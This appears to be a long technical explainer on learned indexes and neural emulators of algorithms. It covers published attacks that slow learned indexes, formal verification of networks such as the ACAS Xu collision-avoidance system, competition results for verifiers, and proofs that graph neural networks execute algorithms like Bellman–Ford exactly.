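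An uncertainty score can also be low when the prediction is wrong. If a network always returns its input unchanged, one long jump and two short ones give the same result, so the score is zero even though the prediction is wrong whenever anything moves. Lakshmanan and Chopra produced this failure when they trained networks only to make the two results agree. The disagreement fell about a millionfold, while the error against the real solver stayed the same.

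Their normally trained networks avoided that extreme. Across 54 combinations of system, jump length and test set, the score's median result at picking out the largest errors was 0.76, where guessing would get 0.5. But in one test of the ball simulation with unfamiliar gravity and bounciness, the result was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The network was miscounting collisions with the walls, and comparing long and short jumps didn't expose the mistake.

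### Speed against conventional code

In 2017, Kraska and colleagues tested learned indexes on about 200 million map longitudes. Their fastest learned index took 82 nanoseconds per lookup and used 1.5 megabytes of memory, while the fastest B-tree took 265 nanoseconds and used 13 megabytes. The gains were smaller on text keys, where most of the learned designs were slower than a B-tree. In *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020), Marcus, Kipf and colleagues confirmed that learned indexes could beat well-tuned conventional ones on data that fits in memory and doesn't change.

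*Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) gives more recent timings. The PGM-index divides the sorted keys into stretches and fits a straight line to each, using as few lines as possible while keeping every prediction within a chosen error, here 128 positions. The table shows lookup times in microseconds on six real-world datasets of 200 or 800 million keys. The B+-tree is a common type of B-tree, and RMI is Kraska and colleagues' design. The first three columns of times are for data with 10 per cent extra keys added at random, and in the last two an attacker chose the extra keys.

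| Dataset | B+-tree | RMI | PGM-index | B+-tree, attacked | PGM-index, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amzn | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Osmc | 0.96 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Face | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| YCSB | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Longitudes | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Longlat | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With random extra keys, the PGM-index took 4 to 18 per cent less time than the B+-tree on five datasets and 5 per cent more on the sixth. RMI was faster than the B+-tree on three datasets and took about 50 per cent longer on the other three. The PGM-index's memory savings were much larger than its time savings, as the B+-tree used at least 3.9 times as much memory on every dataset. These results cover only lookups at one error setting. *Evaluating Learned Spatial Indexes* (2026) describes systematic comparisons of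 indexes for map data as still limited.

The results for filters are less favourable. In *How to Train Your Filter*, Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026) compared learned filters with two newer kinds of conventional filter on four real datasets. When queries resembled the training data, learned filters had up to 100 times fewer false positives for the same memory. But their queries took up to 10,000 times longer. Some of the difference arose because the learned filters were written in Python and the others in C or C++, but Sabale and colleagues found that running the model took most of the time. When a few items made up most of the queries, giving a learned filter more memory sometimes raised its false-positive rate from 1 per cent to over 40 per cent.

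Lakshmanan and Chopra compared their networks with textbook solvers rather than tuned ones. Their largest speedup, 734-fold, came from comparing a network on a graphics processor with a solver handling one case at a time on an ordinary processor. They accept that a solver written for the graphics processor would narrow the gap, so their results don't show that the system is faster than tuned conventional code.

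### Attacks that force slow cases

Someone who can add records to a database may be able to slow down a learned index without making any answer wrong. Sato and colleagues' attack adds runs of new keys next to existing ones. Each run shifts the position of every later key, and a straight line can't fit the jump, so the PGM-index needs more lines.

Adding 10 per cent of keys in this way made the index up to 120 times larger. The index that grew the most was exceptionally small to begin with, and at 1.2 megabytes it was still 13 times smaller than the B+-tree. On the other real-world datasets, the index became 1.5 to 6.7 times larger. Lookups became up to 22 per cent slower, which made the PGM-index slower than the B+-tree on four of the six datasets. The attacker has to know all the existing keys and add the new ones before the index is built.

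An index that adapts to new data gives attackers more to exploit. Yang and colleagues attacked ALEX, which splits a group of keys in two when lookups in that group become too slow. If an attacker inserts many copies of the same key, no split can separate them, so ALEX keeps splitting the group and doubling a table of pointers until the computer runs out of memory. A few hundred insertions were enough, provided the database allowed duplicate keys. In another attack, long runs of consecutive keys forced ALEX to retrain its models repeatedly, which cut its operations per second by a factor of up to 1,641.

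In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) found smaller effects on ALEX. Keys added before construction slowed lookups by at most 3 per cent, while keys inserted afterwards made them up to 2.8 times slower. Jue timed lookups separately from insertions, so these figures exclude the time ALEX spent reorganising itself.

Filters face a different attack, in which someone who measures response times can discover which absent items cause a disk search and then request them repeatedly. Sabale and colleagues tested the adaptive filter, a conventional design that changes its stored data after each false positive to avoid repeating it. Its false-positive rate stays below a chosen limit for any sequence of queries, and under attack the rate was up to 1,000 times lower than that of other filters. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) describes learned filters that are also designed to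 resist attackers and that combine a model with hardened conventional filters.

Slow cases can also arise without an attacker. In Jue's tests, keys inserted at random often did as much damage as targeted ones. Jue points out that ordinary data growth or a transfer of data from another system could have a similar effect. An engineer who needs every lookup to finish by a deadline would therefore have to test a learned index on the data it may hold later as well as the data it holds now.

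## Proving a property for every input in a region

An engineer can guarantee how a learned index behaves on its stored keys by running its model on every one. Most emulators have more possible inputs than that. A route planner that accepts any travel time between 0 and 1, for example, could receive more combinations of travel times than any computer could try. A verifier, a program that analyses a network's weights, can sometimes cover all of them by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once.

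The engineer gives the verifier a precondition, such as "every input lies between 0 and 1", and a postcondition, such as "the output is at most 1.5". The verifier may prove that the postcondition holds for every input in the region, find a counterexample (an input in the region whose output breaks the postcondition), or run out of time.

### Bounds through a two-neuron network

Many of the networks that verifiers handle consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z), so a negative sum becomes 0. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and two such neurons:

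h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose a network takes two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and outputs the gap between them, y. We want to prove that y is at most 1.5 for every such input. The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of possible values one layer at a time.

1. The sum a − b is lowest when a is 0 and b is 1, and highest when a is 1 and b is 0, so it lies between −1 and 1. The same is true of b − a.
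2. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5. It allows h₁ and h₂ to equal 1 at the same time, although a can't be larger than b while b is larger than a. The method records only each neuron's range, so it ignores that h₁ and h₂ both depend on the same two inputs.

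Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. If a ≥ b, then b − a is not positive, so h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If a < b, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so this bound holds throughout the region.

We could also split the input region into four squares by cutting both ranges at 0.5. When a and b are in the same half, each neuron outputs at most 0.5, so y is at most 1. When they are in different halves, one neuron always outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 1.

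No amount of splitting can prove that y ≤ 0.9, because the output is 1 when a is 1 and b is 0. A verifier that finds this input can report it as a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on it once.

Linear bounds often avoid the need to split. They replace each neuron's range with a formula that still contains the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 is never below max(0, z). Applying this to both neurons gives

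y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel out, which proves the result in one step. In larger networks, the straight lines leave gaps that build up from layer to layer, so verifiers still have to split the problem into cases. A neuron whose sum can be either positive or negative may need two cases, so 300 such neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this exponential growth limits which networks a verifier can handle.

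### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

Researchers have tested many verifiers on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises its own aircraft (the ownship) on how to avoid another (the intruder). It can report no conflict or recommend a left or right turn, either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second).

The designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The first version would have needed hundreds of gigabytes. A coarser one needed 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for certified aircraft hardware, according to Sheikhi and Bak (2023) in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table, so the table is the reference algorithm and the networks together are the emulator. Sheikhi and Bak's figure of 5 megabytes for the networks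 implies a compression factor of about 400, although published accounts often describe it as a thousandfold.

The system chooses a network based on its previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores each of the five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

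*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle. One property is that the system will advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. To prove it, the solver searches for an input that meets this condition but for which the network does not advise a turn. Any such input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

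Without the ReLUs, the search would be a linear programming problem, for which the simplex algorithm is a standard method. Reluplex extends simplex by treating the sum entering each ReLU and the value leaving it as separate variables. These variables can temporarily violate the ReLU function, and Reluplex corrects them as the search proceeds. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver may have to split some neurons into cases to guarantee that it finishes, but can often avoid doing so.

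*DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete. Sound means that the property holds whenever the solver reports a proof, and complete means that the solver always reaches an answer given enough time. The original ACAS Xu problems took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools are now much faster. The ten original properties give 186 problems, because four of them apply to all 45 networks. Three tools solved every problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The winning tool needed less than two seconds for many of the problems.

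Each proof covers every input in a continuous region, which no finite number of tests could do, but it concerns only a single piece of advice from a single network. A counterexample likewise shows one decision that breaks a stated rule, which may or may not lead to a collision. Showing whether the aircraft stay apart requires analysing the whole encounter as a closed loop.

### Searching backwards from a collision

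Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tried to prove that an early prototype of the compressed system prevents collisions. They defined a collision as any moment when the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, beyond the system's range.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, made assumptions that favour the system: the intruder flies in a straight line, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows all advice exactly and immediately. A real system would face worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

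They also analysed a modified system that rounds, or quantizes, the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds before passing them to a network. Situations that round to the same values receive the same advice, so one run of the network covers them all. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the network's layers, and the method works for a network of any size or design. But the number of rounded situations grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so the method suits a controller with five inputs much better than one that reads images.

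The search starts from the collisions and works backwards.

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading, latest advice and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet a second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
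3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier situations, and discard any in which the system would have given different advice.
4. Repeat from the situations that remain. If none remain, no encounter can end in that group of collisions. If one lies outside the system's range, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

A path found in this way might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they could halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that some rounded version is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

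With the coarse settings above, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original system collided too. In one example, the aircraft ended 309 feet apart, down from 765 feet one second earlier. The search traced the path back 58 seconds to a distance of 62,001 feet. The table shows this collision and three others, all from the original networks.

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happened |
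|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship had already left the intruder's path, and the system turned it back. |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system kept advising a right turn in the final seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the collision. |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision. |

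In the last case, the intruder was almost directly behind the ownship. The network receives the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees, so a tiny movement changed the input from one end of the range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

The second case is also worrying because the collision would not have happened without the system. Designers often judge collision-avoidance systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause new collisions.

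Bak and Tran didn't replay these encounters with the original table, so their results don't show how many of the faults came from the compression. The first collision might be due to the system's limited range, and the table could have the same limit. They suggest extending that range or adding advice not to turn.

### Collisions that simulations missed

Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations of aircraft at the same altitude, under the same favourable assumptions. About one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision, typically with a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million. A test of 1.5 million encounters of that kind, the number used in an earlier study of the system, would have had about a 93 per cent chance of finding no collisions.

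The simulations also missed collisions at higher speeds. For aircraft at the same altitude, the fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. For aircraft that began at different altitudes, the fastest was 343 feet per second in the simulations and 964 in the backward search.

### The speeds at which a proof succeeded

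Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran limited its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second, instead of allowing speeds as low as 100. They also halved the rounding steps for position and speed. The search checked 3.7 million groups in about 32 minutes on a large server and found no path to a collision, which proved that the rounded system was safe under this narrower precondition.

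The lower end of this range is about 1,100 kilometres an hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises. When Bak and Tran tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet a second, the proof failed, and they searched further and found the collision at 964 feet a second shown in the table. Limiting the intruder to low speeds didn't make the system safe either.

The proof covers the networks only with rounding, so an aircraft would have to use the rounded version to benefit from it. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second get 2,200 feet closer between checks, so they could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of situations to cover the movement between checks.

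An earlier study used 227 hours of processor time to prove safety for a similar but simpler system, with each aircraft's speed fixed at a single value. With the speeds fixed at the same two values, the backward search proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute.

The original networks without rounding are much harder to analyse. Sheikhi and Bak wrote in 2023 that a full closed-loop proof was probably beyond existing tools. They proposed a series of easier problems that fix most of the starting conditions, and harder variants with sensor errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. No system could be safe against every possible intruder, because a faster aircraft could keep turning towards the ownship until they collided.

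### Keeping part of the table

Damour and co-authors have proposed a hybrid ACAS Xu that keeps the table for situations in which a verifier can't prove that the network behaves correctly. Engineers can use the verifier's proofs to decide where to trust the network before the aircraft flies, whereas an uncertainty gate uses scores to decide during operation.

Suppose engineers divide the possible inputs into small regions and use a verifier to check whether the network gives the same advice as the table throughout each one. The network handles the regions where the proof succeeds, and the table handles the rest. The proof is likely to fail near inputs where the table's advice changes, because the network won't switch at exactly the same points.

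The memory saving depends on how many regions fail. By Sheikhi and Bak's figures, keeping a share s of the table would take about 5 + 2,000s megabytes. Keeping 1 per cent would take about 25 megabytes and keeping 10 per cent about 205, plus a record in either case of which regions use the table.

If the network and the table agree on every input in the accepted regions, the hybrid always gives the same advice as the full table. It therefore behaves identically over a whole encounter, so any closed-loop proof for the table also applies to the hybrid, and the hybrid has any faults the table has. Proving a weaker property, such as that the network advises some kind of turn whenever the table does, wouldn't be enough, because the aircraft could follow a different path and reach situations that the table would have avoided.

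### Size and speed limits in 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) listed seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 report lists thirteen, which ran on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on a graphics processor. It solved 94 per cent of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

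The table gives its results on six sets of problems. The time limits are averages per problem.

| What the networks do | Weights per network | Inputs | Time limit | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100 |
| Database and video-streaming tasks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 111 seconds | 100 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes | 99 |
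| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 100 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80 |
| Image recognition (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 62 |

The number of weights in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The tool solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but only 62 per cent of those for transformers with about 70,000. Difficulty also depends heavily on the width of the input region, and some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems had removed the easiest cases, so the tool would have solved a larger share of an unfiltered sample.

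The database problems are the closest to the emulators in earlier sections. Some involve checking whether a learned index keeps its error within a limit for every key in a range. Others involve checking whether a learned estimator obeys a rule, for example that a stricter query cannot match more records. The winning tool proved all 194 properties in the set, which also covers video streaming. But the researchers who set the problems had simplified the systems first. The tools could not easily handle a learned index made of many models, so the researchers trained one larger network instead.

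The image problems cover much narrower regions. In the transformer set, each colour value of a particular picture can change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A proof shows that the network gives the same label to all these versions of the picture, but it doesn't apply to any other picture.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. In one set of networks for recognising small pictures, a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 labelled 84 per cent of test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent of the test pictures, the winning tool could prove that the label was right and stayed the same under such changes. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

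Proofs for these networks can also take a lot of computing time. On six of the networks, the winning tool attempted 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and failed to finish 2,994. Those unfinished attempts alone took about 35 days of running time.

An emulator that repeats its processor is likely to be even harder to verify, because a verifier must treat each round as more layers. If the bounds became 1.5 times wider in every round, they would be more than 3,000 times wider after 20 rounds. None of the benchmarks described for the competition uses a graph neural network, the usual design for an emulator's processor, although one of the tools, NNV, can analyse such networks. A proof of this kind also applies to only one input size, so covering lists or graphs of every size requires a different approach.

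### Errors in verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a claimed proof usually comes with nothing that a simple program could check. The competition accepts such a claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

This rule did not settle whether the proofs from a tool called ACT are correct. ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the small-transformer problems, compared with 123 for the overall winner, but it finished tenth and gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The researchers who set the small-transformer problems had removed those with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose false proofs.

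Other sets of problems test the verifiers themselves. One consists of networks built from logical formulas, so the organisers know from the start which properties hold. Another contains counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955. Its developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that made the tool's counterexamples invalid.

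Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems and gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A clean record in a competition is still only a test result. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to supply a proof that others can check. These proofs would serve the same purpose as the certificates described earlier.

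### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Many verifiers use exact real arithmetic, while computers usually round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. If a computer then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, although it would get 1 if it subtracted before adding. A verifier using exact arithmetic could therefore prove that a network's result is always 1 when the network could still return 0.

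Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually much smaller, but they can change the answer when two scores are nearly equal. Two computers may also give different results because they add the same numbers in a different order. Bak and Tran note that verification methods can become unsound for this reason.

The problem affected the competition's own rules, which in earlier years accepted a counterexample that broke the stated conditions by a small amount. One tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the permitted region. In 2026, a counterexample had to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking the postcondition, the tool received full points, but the result didn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

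Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because a borderline case may still give a different result on another computer. An engineer can leave a margin instead. If rounding can change each ACAS Xu score by at most 0.0001, the verifier should prove that the score for the right advice is more than 0.0002 below every other score. Some verifiers account for rounding directly, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

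Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the difficulty because it runs the actual network on each rounded situation. The result depends on the aircraft's computer giving the same advice as the computer used for the proof. Engineers could check this by running the network on every rounded situation again, using the aircraft's computer.

### Approval for use in aircraft

Aircraft makers need approval from certification authorities before they can use a learned component in a safety-critical function. Collins Aerospace, which supplied one of the competition's problem sets, says that approval requires high-assurance design and verification methods. It calls checking a network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the network has no "unintended functionalities". In support, it cites *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a 2023 report it wrote with EASA, the European Union's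 aviation safety agency.

The company's problems concern networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, using a series of sensor readings. Engineers could use the estimates to plan maintenance, or to inform pilots about the state of a part during flight. The problems cover three kinds of property:

- small changes in some of the readings must not change the estimate too much
- the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain readings rise or fall
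- when the readings lie in stated ranges, the estimate must lie in a stated range too.

Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. The first two properties apply only around particular readings from a test set, so a proof of either does not cover a flight whose readings lie elsewhere. The third can cover a wider region, but somebody has to decide which estimates are acceptable there.

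Bak and Tran suggest that their rounded networks could also appeal to certifiers, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large table, and certifiers could in principle examine its output for every entry. For ACAS Xu, certifiers would also need evidence about whole encounters, since the prototype's networks satisfied many of the properties of single decisions and still steered an aircraft into a collision.

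## Emulators proved to compute the algorithm

A verifier's proof covers inputs of only one size, but a route planner needs a guarantee for maps of every size. Researchers can provide that guarantee by proving that a network carries out the steps of the reference algorithm, because every theorem about the algorithm then applies to the network.

### A network with five weights

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, start with a network small enough to write out. It imitates one round of Bellman–Ford, which updates the estimated travel time d(v) to each junction v. If t(u,v) is the travel time of the road from u to v, the network computes

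d(v) ← max(0, r × min over u of [ max(0, p × d(u) + q × t(u,v) + a) ] + b).

The minimum covers v's neighbours and v itself, and training adjusts the five weights p, q, r, a and b.

With p = q = r = 1 and a = b = 0, this is exactly the Bellman–Ford update, so some setting of the weights computes the algorithm. This doesn't show that training will find such a setting. Training might stop at weights that fit the examples but fail on other inputs. A company about to install a trained network also needs to know whether that network's weights, perhaps p = 1.98, q = 2.03 and r = 0.5, are close enough to a correct setting. Researchers have proved results of all three kinds, and a short summary of any of them can sound like "the network provably runs Bellman–Ford".

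For this tiny network, Nerem and colleagues show that the company can answer its question with eight training graphs, each a path of one or two roads. If the network's error is below 0.005 at every junction of these paths, its output after one round on any map differs from the correct value by at most 10 per cent of that value plus 0.1. Eight graphs are enough because the network can behave in only four ways, depending on which of its two max functions, if any, return zero. Each way is a simple linear formula, and the eight paths rule out the wrong ones.

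### A training loss that works as a certificate

The main theorem covers a larger graph neural network with L layers. In each layer, a small ReLU network processes each neighbour's numbers and the travel time of the connecting road. The layer takes the minimum of the results, and another small network combines this minimum with the node's own numbers. Each small network has m layers. The whole network should reproduce K rounds of Bellman–Ford, where K is at most L, and so find the fastest routes that use at most K roads.

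The training set must include a particular collection of small graphs, most of them paths of K + 1 roads on which at most two travel times are not zero. Training minimises

average absolute error + η × (number of non-zero weights),

where η sets the penalty for each non-zero weight. Let M be the number of reachable nodes in the training set and let N = mL + mK + K. Suppose the network's loss is within ε of the lowest possible, and 0 < ε < η < 1/(2MN). Then on every graph, and for every node,

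(1 − Mε) × D ≤ output ≤ (1 + Mε) × D,

where D is the correct travel time after K rounds.

The proof depends on counting non-zero weights. N is the smallest number of them that can compute the algorithm, which is 10 if L, K and m are all 2. An extra non-zero weight would add η to the loss, putting the network more than ε above the minimum. With fewer than N, the network would make errors on the training graphs that increase the loss by more than the missing weights reduce it. A network within ε of the minimum therefore has exactly N non-zero weights. It reduces to a chain of multiplications, additions and minimums much like the five-weight example, and the training graphs determine the remaining values. The conditions also require Mε to be less than 1/(2N), so with N = 10 every travel time is within 5 per cent of the correct one.

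The lowest possible loss is known to be ηN, so a developer can check whether the theorem applies to a trained network by calculating its loss. In the published version, presented at a learning-theory conference in 2026, Nerem and colleagues summarise the result as an error proportional to ε.

Standard training can't directly minimise a count of non-zero weights, because the count changes in jumps. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the total size of the weights. They trained a network on two rounds of Bellman–Ford and report that its loss was low enough for the theorem to apply. They then tested it on random graphs with one pass and with three passes, which cover six rounds. The table gives the average relative error in per cent, with and without the penalty.

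| Nodes in graph | One pass, no penalty | One pass, penalty | Three passes, no penalty | Three passes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 9.5 | 0.4 |

The penalised network's error didn't build up over three passes, but the theorem allows it to. On Mohsenvand's map, the farthest town was 63 roads from the start, so a network that covers two roads per pass would need 32 passes. If each pass added 1 per cent, the errors could compound to make the final time 37 per cent too long.

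The theorem requires that travel times not be negative and that the number marking an unreached junction be larger than the sum of all travel times on the map. It treats weights as exact real numbers, so it doesn't account for rounding. It bounds the error in travel times, but the network could still rank two nearly equal routes in the wrong order.

### Discrete emulators

*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) restricts what a network can represent enough that an engineer can check every case. After each step, every node and link must be in one of a fixed, finite set of states. For Dijkstra's algorithm, a node's state might show whether the search has reached it. Travel times stay outside these states as ordinary numbers.

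1. Each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour. The network ranks the neighbours by their states and uses the numbers only to break ties, for instance by choosing the shortest of several equally ranked roads.
2. The node's new state depends only on its old state and this message.
3. A separate component updates the numbers. Depending on the states, it can keep a number, increase it by one, or send it along a link and add it to others.

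The network therefore never has to learn addition. It learns when to add, and conventional arithmetic does the rest.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network to predict the states at each step from the correct states at the previous step. Training used graphs of at most 16 nodes and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They tested six algorithms, including Dijkstra's and depth-first search, on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, and every answer was entirely right in all five training runs. On the largest shortest-path problems, the better of two ordinary emulators got 84.5 per cent of the nodes right but got no graph entirely right.

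The proof works by checking every case. If a node can be in four states and a link in three, and a node's next state depends on its own state, the sender's state and the state of the link between them, there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations. An engineer can run the network on all of them and compare the results with the algorithm. The engineer must also confirm that, for every combination of states, having the best number raises a neighbour's score, so that ties always break the right way. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks in this way. If the network gets every case right, it gets every step right, and therefore the whole run on a graph of any size. The same reasoning made 200 tests enough to prove the schoolbook adder correct.

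Training may still fail, but a badly trained network would fail the check, so nobody would install it. The conventional arithmetic rounds travel times as it would in an ordinary program. In practice, a network would also need its own rule for when to stop, because the experiments took the number of steps from the reference algorithm's run on each input.

The design also excludes some algorithms. A node can't average its neighbours' values in one step, and the published version doesn't handle algorithms that need information about the whole graph or calculations that mix several kinds of number.

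Step-by-step supervision also mattered. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on breadth-first search without it, none achieved a perfect validation score. The best networks used their k states to label nodes by distance from the start, and made errors beyond distance k.

### A proof that covers training

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nerem and colleagues don't prove that ordinary training ever reaches the low loss their theorem requires. This paper's own theorem covers training, but for an idealised network.

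The developer first writes the algorithm as instructions for a single node, in the form "if these bits have this pattern, set those bits". The developer then trains many small networks on these instructions, each from different random starting weights. In use, every node averages the outputs of all the networks, rounds each average to 0 or 1, and sends some of the resulting bits to its neighbours. Rounding makes exact results possible because an average that falls on the right side of the threshold becomes the correct bit, with no error left over for the next step.

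To prove that it will be on the right side, Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues assume the layers are infinitely wide. Training then follows a known formula, the neural tangent kernel, so they can calculate the average that infinitely many networks would produce. A large enough finite group comes close to that average, so the developer can make the probability of an error-free run as near to 1 as they want.

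The theorem applies to any algorithm in which nodes exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds, provided each node's memory and number of links are limited. For Bellman–Ford with l-bit numbers, the map can have at most 2ˡ − 1 junctions, or 1,023 with 10 bits. Travel times can't be negative, and the total time of any route without repeated junctions can't exceed 2ˡ − 1.

Emulation with this guarantee takes a lot of computation. Bellman–Ford needs at most n − 1 rounds on a map of n junctions, but the bound on the network's steps grows faster than n². The calculated number of small networks is in the thousands even for very short messages or nodes with only a few links. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could therefore train networks only for message flooding, in which nodes pass a message on until everyone has it. They tested these on every tree with seven nodes, and accuracy rose to 100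 per cent as they added networks. For the other algorithms they checked that the instructions were correct.

No real network is infinitely wide, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover any network a company could install. The developer also has to supply the complete algorithm as instructions before training begins. The result matters in theory because it shows that gradient-based training can recover exact rules, but a company that already has the instructions could execute them directly.

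### An emulator of an approximation algorithm

*Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) studies problems with no known fast exact algorithm. One is minimum vertex cover, in which each node has a weight and the goal is to find the set of nodes with the lowest total weight that includes at least one end of every link. A city might face this problem when placing inspectors at junctions so that every road has an inspector at one end or both.

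The reference algorithm gives each link a price, which starts at zero. In each round, every node divides its unused cost equally among its uncovered links, and each link's price rises by the smaller of the two shares it receives. A node joins the cover when the prices of its links add up to the node's cost.

Suppose one road joins A to B and another joins B to C. An inspector costs 3 at A, 4 at B and 3 at C. Splitting B's cost equally between its two roads gives 2 for each, while A and C each have 3 for their only road. Each road's price rises to the smaller amount, 2. The two prices now add up to B's cost, so B joins the cover, which is complete at a cost of 4.

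The prices also limit how far this answer can be from the cheapest one. Every cover must include at least one end of each road, and the prices at a junction never add up to more than its cost, so no cover can cost less than the total of the prices, here 4. The algorithm's cover costs at most twice that total, because each road's price counts at most once at each end. Its cost is therefore at most double the lowest possible. The cost can reach that limit. If a single road joins two junctions that each cost 3, the algorithm puts both in the cover, for a total of 6 instead of 3.

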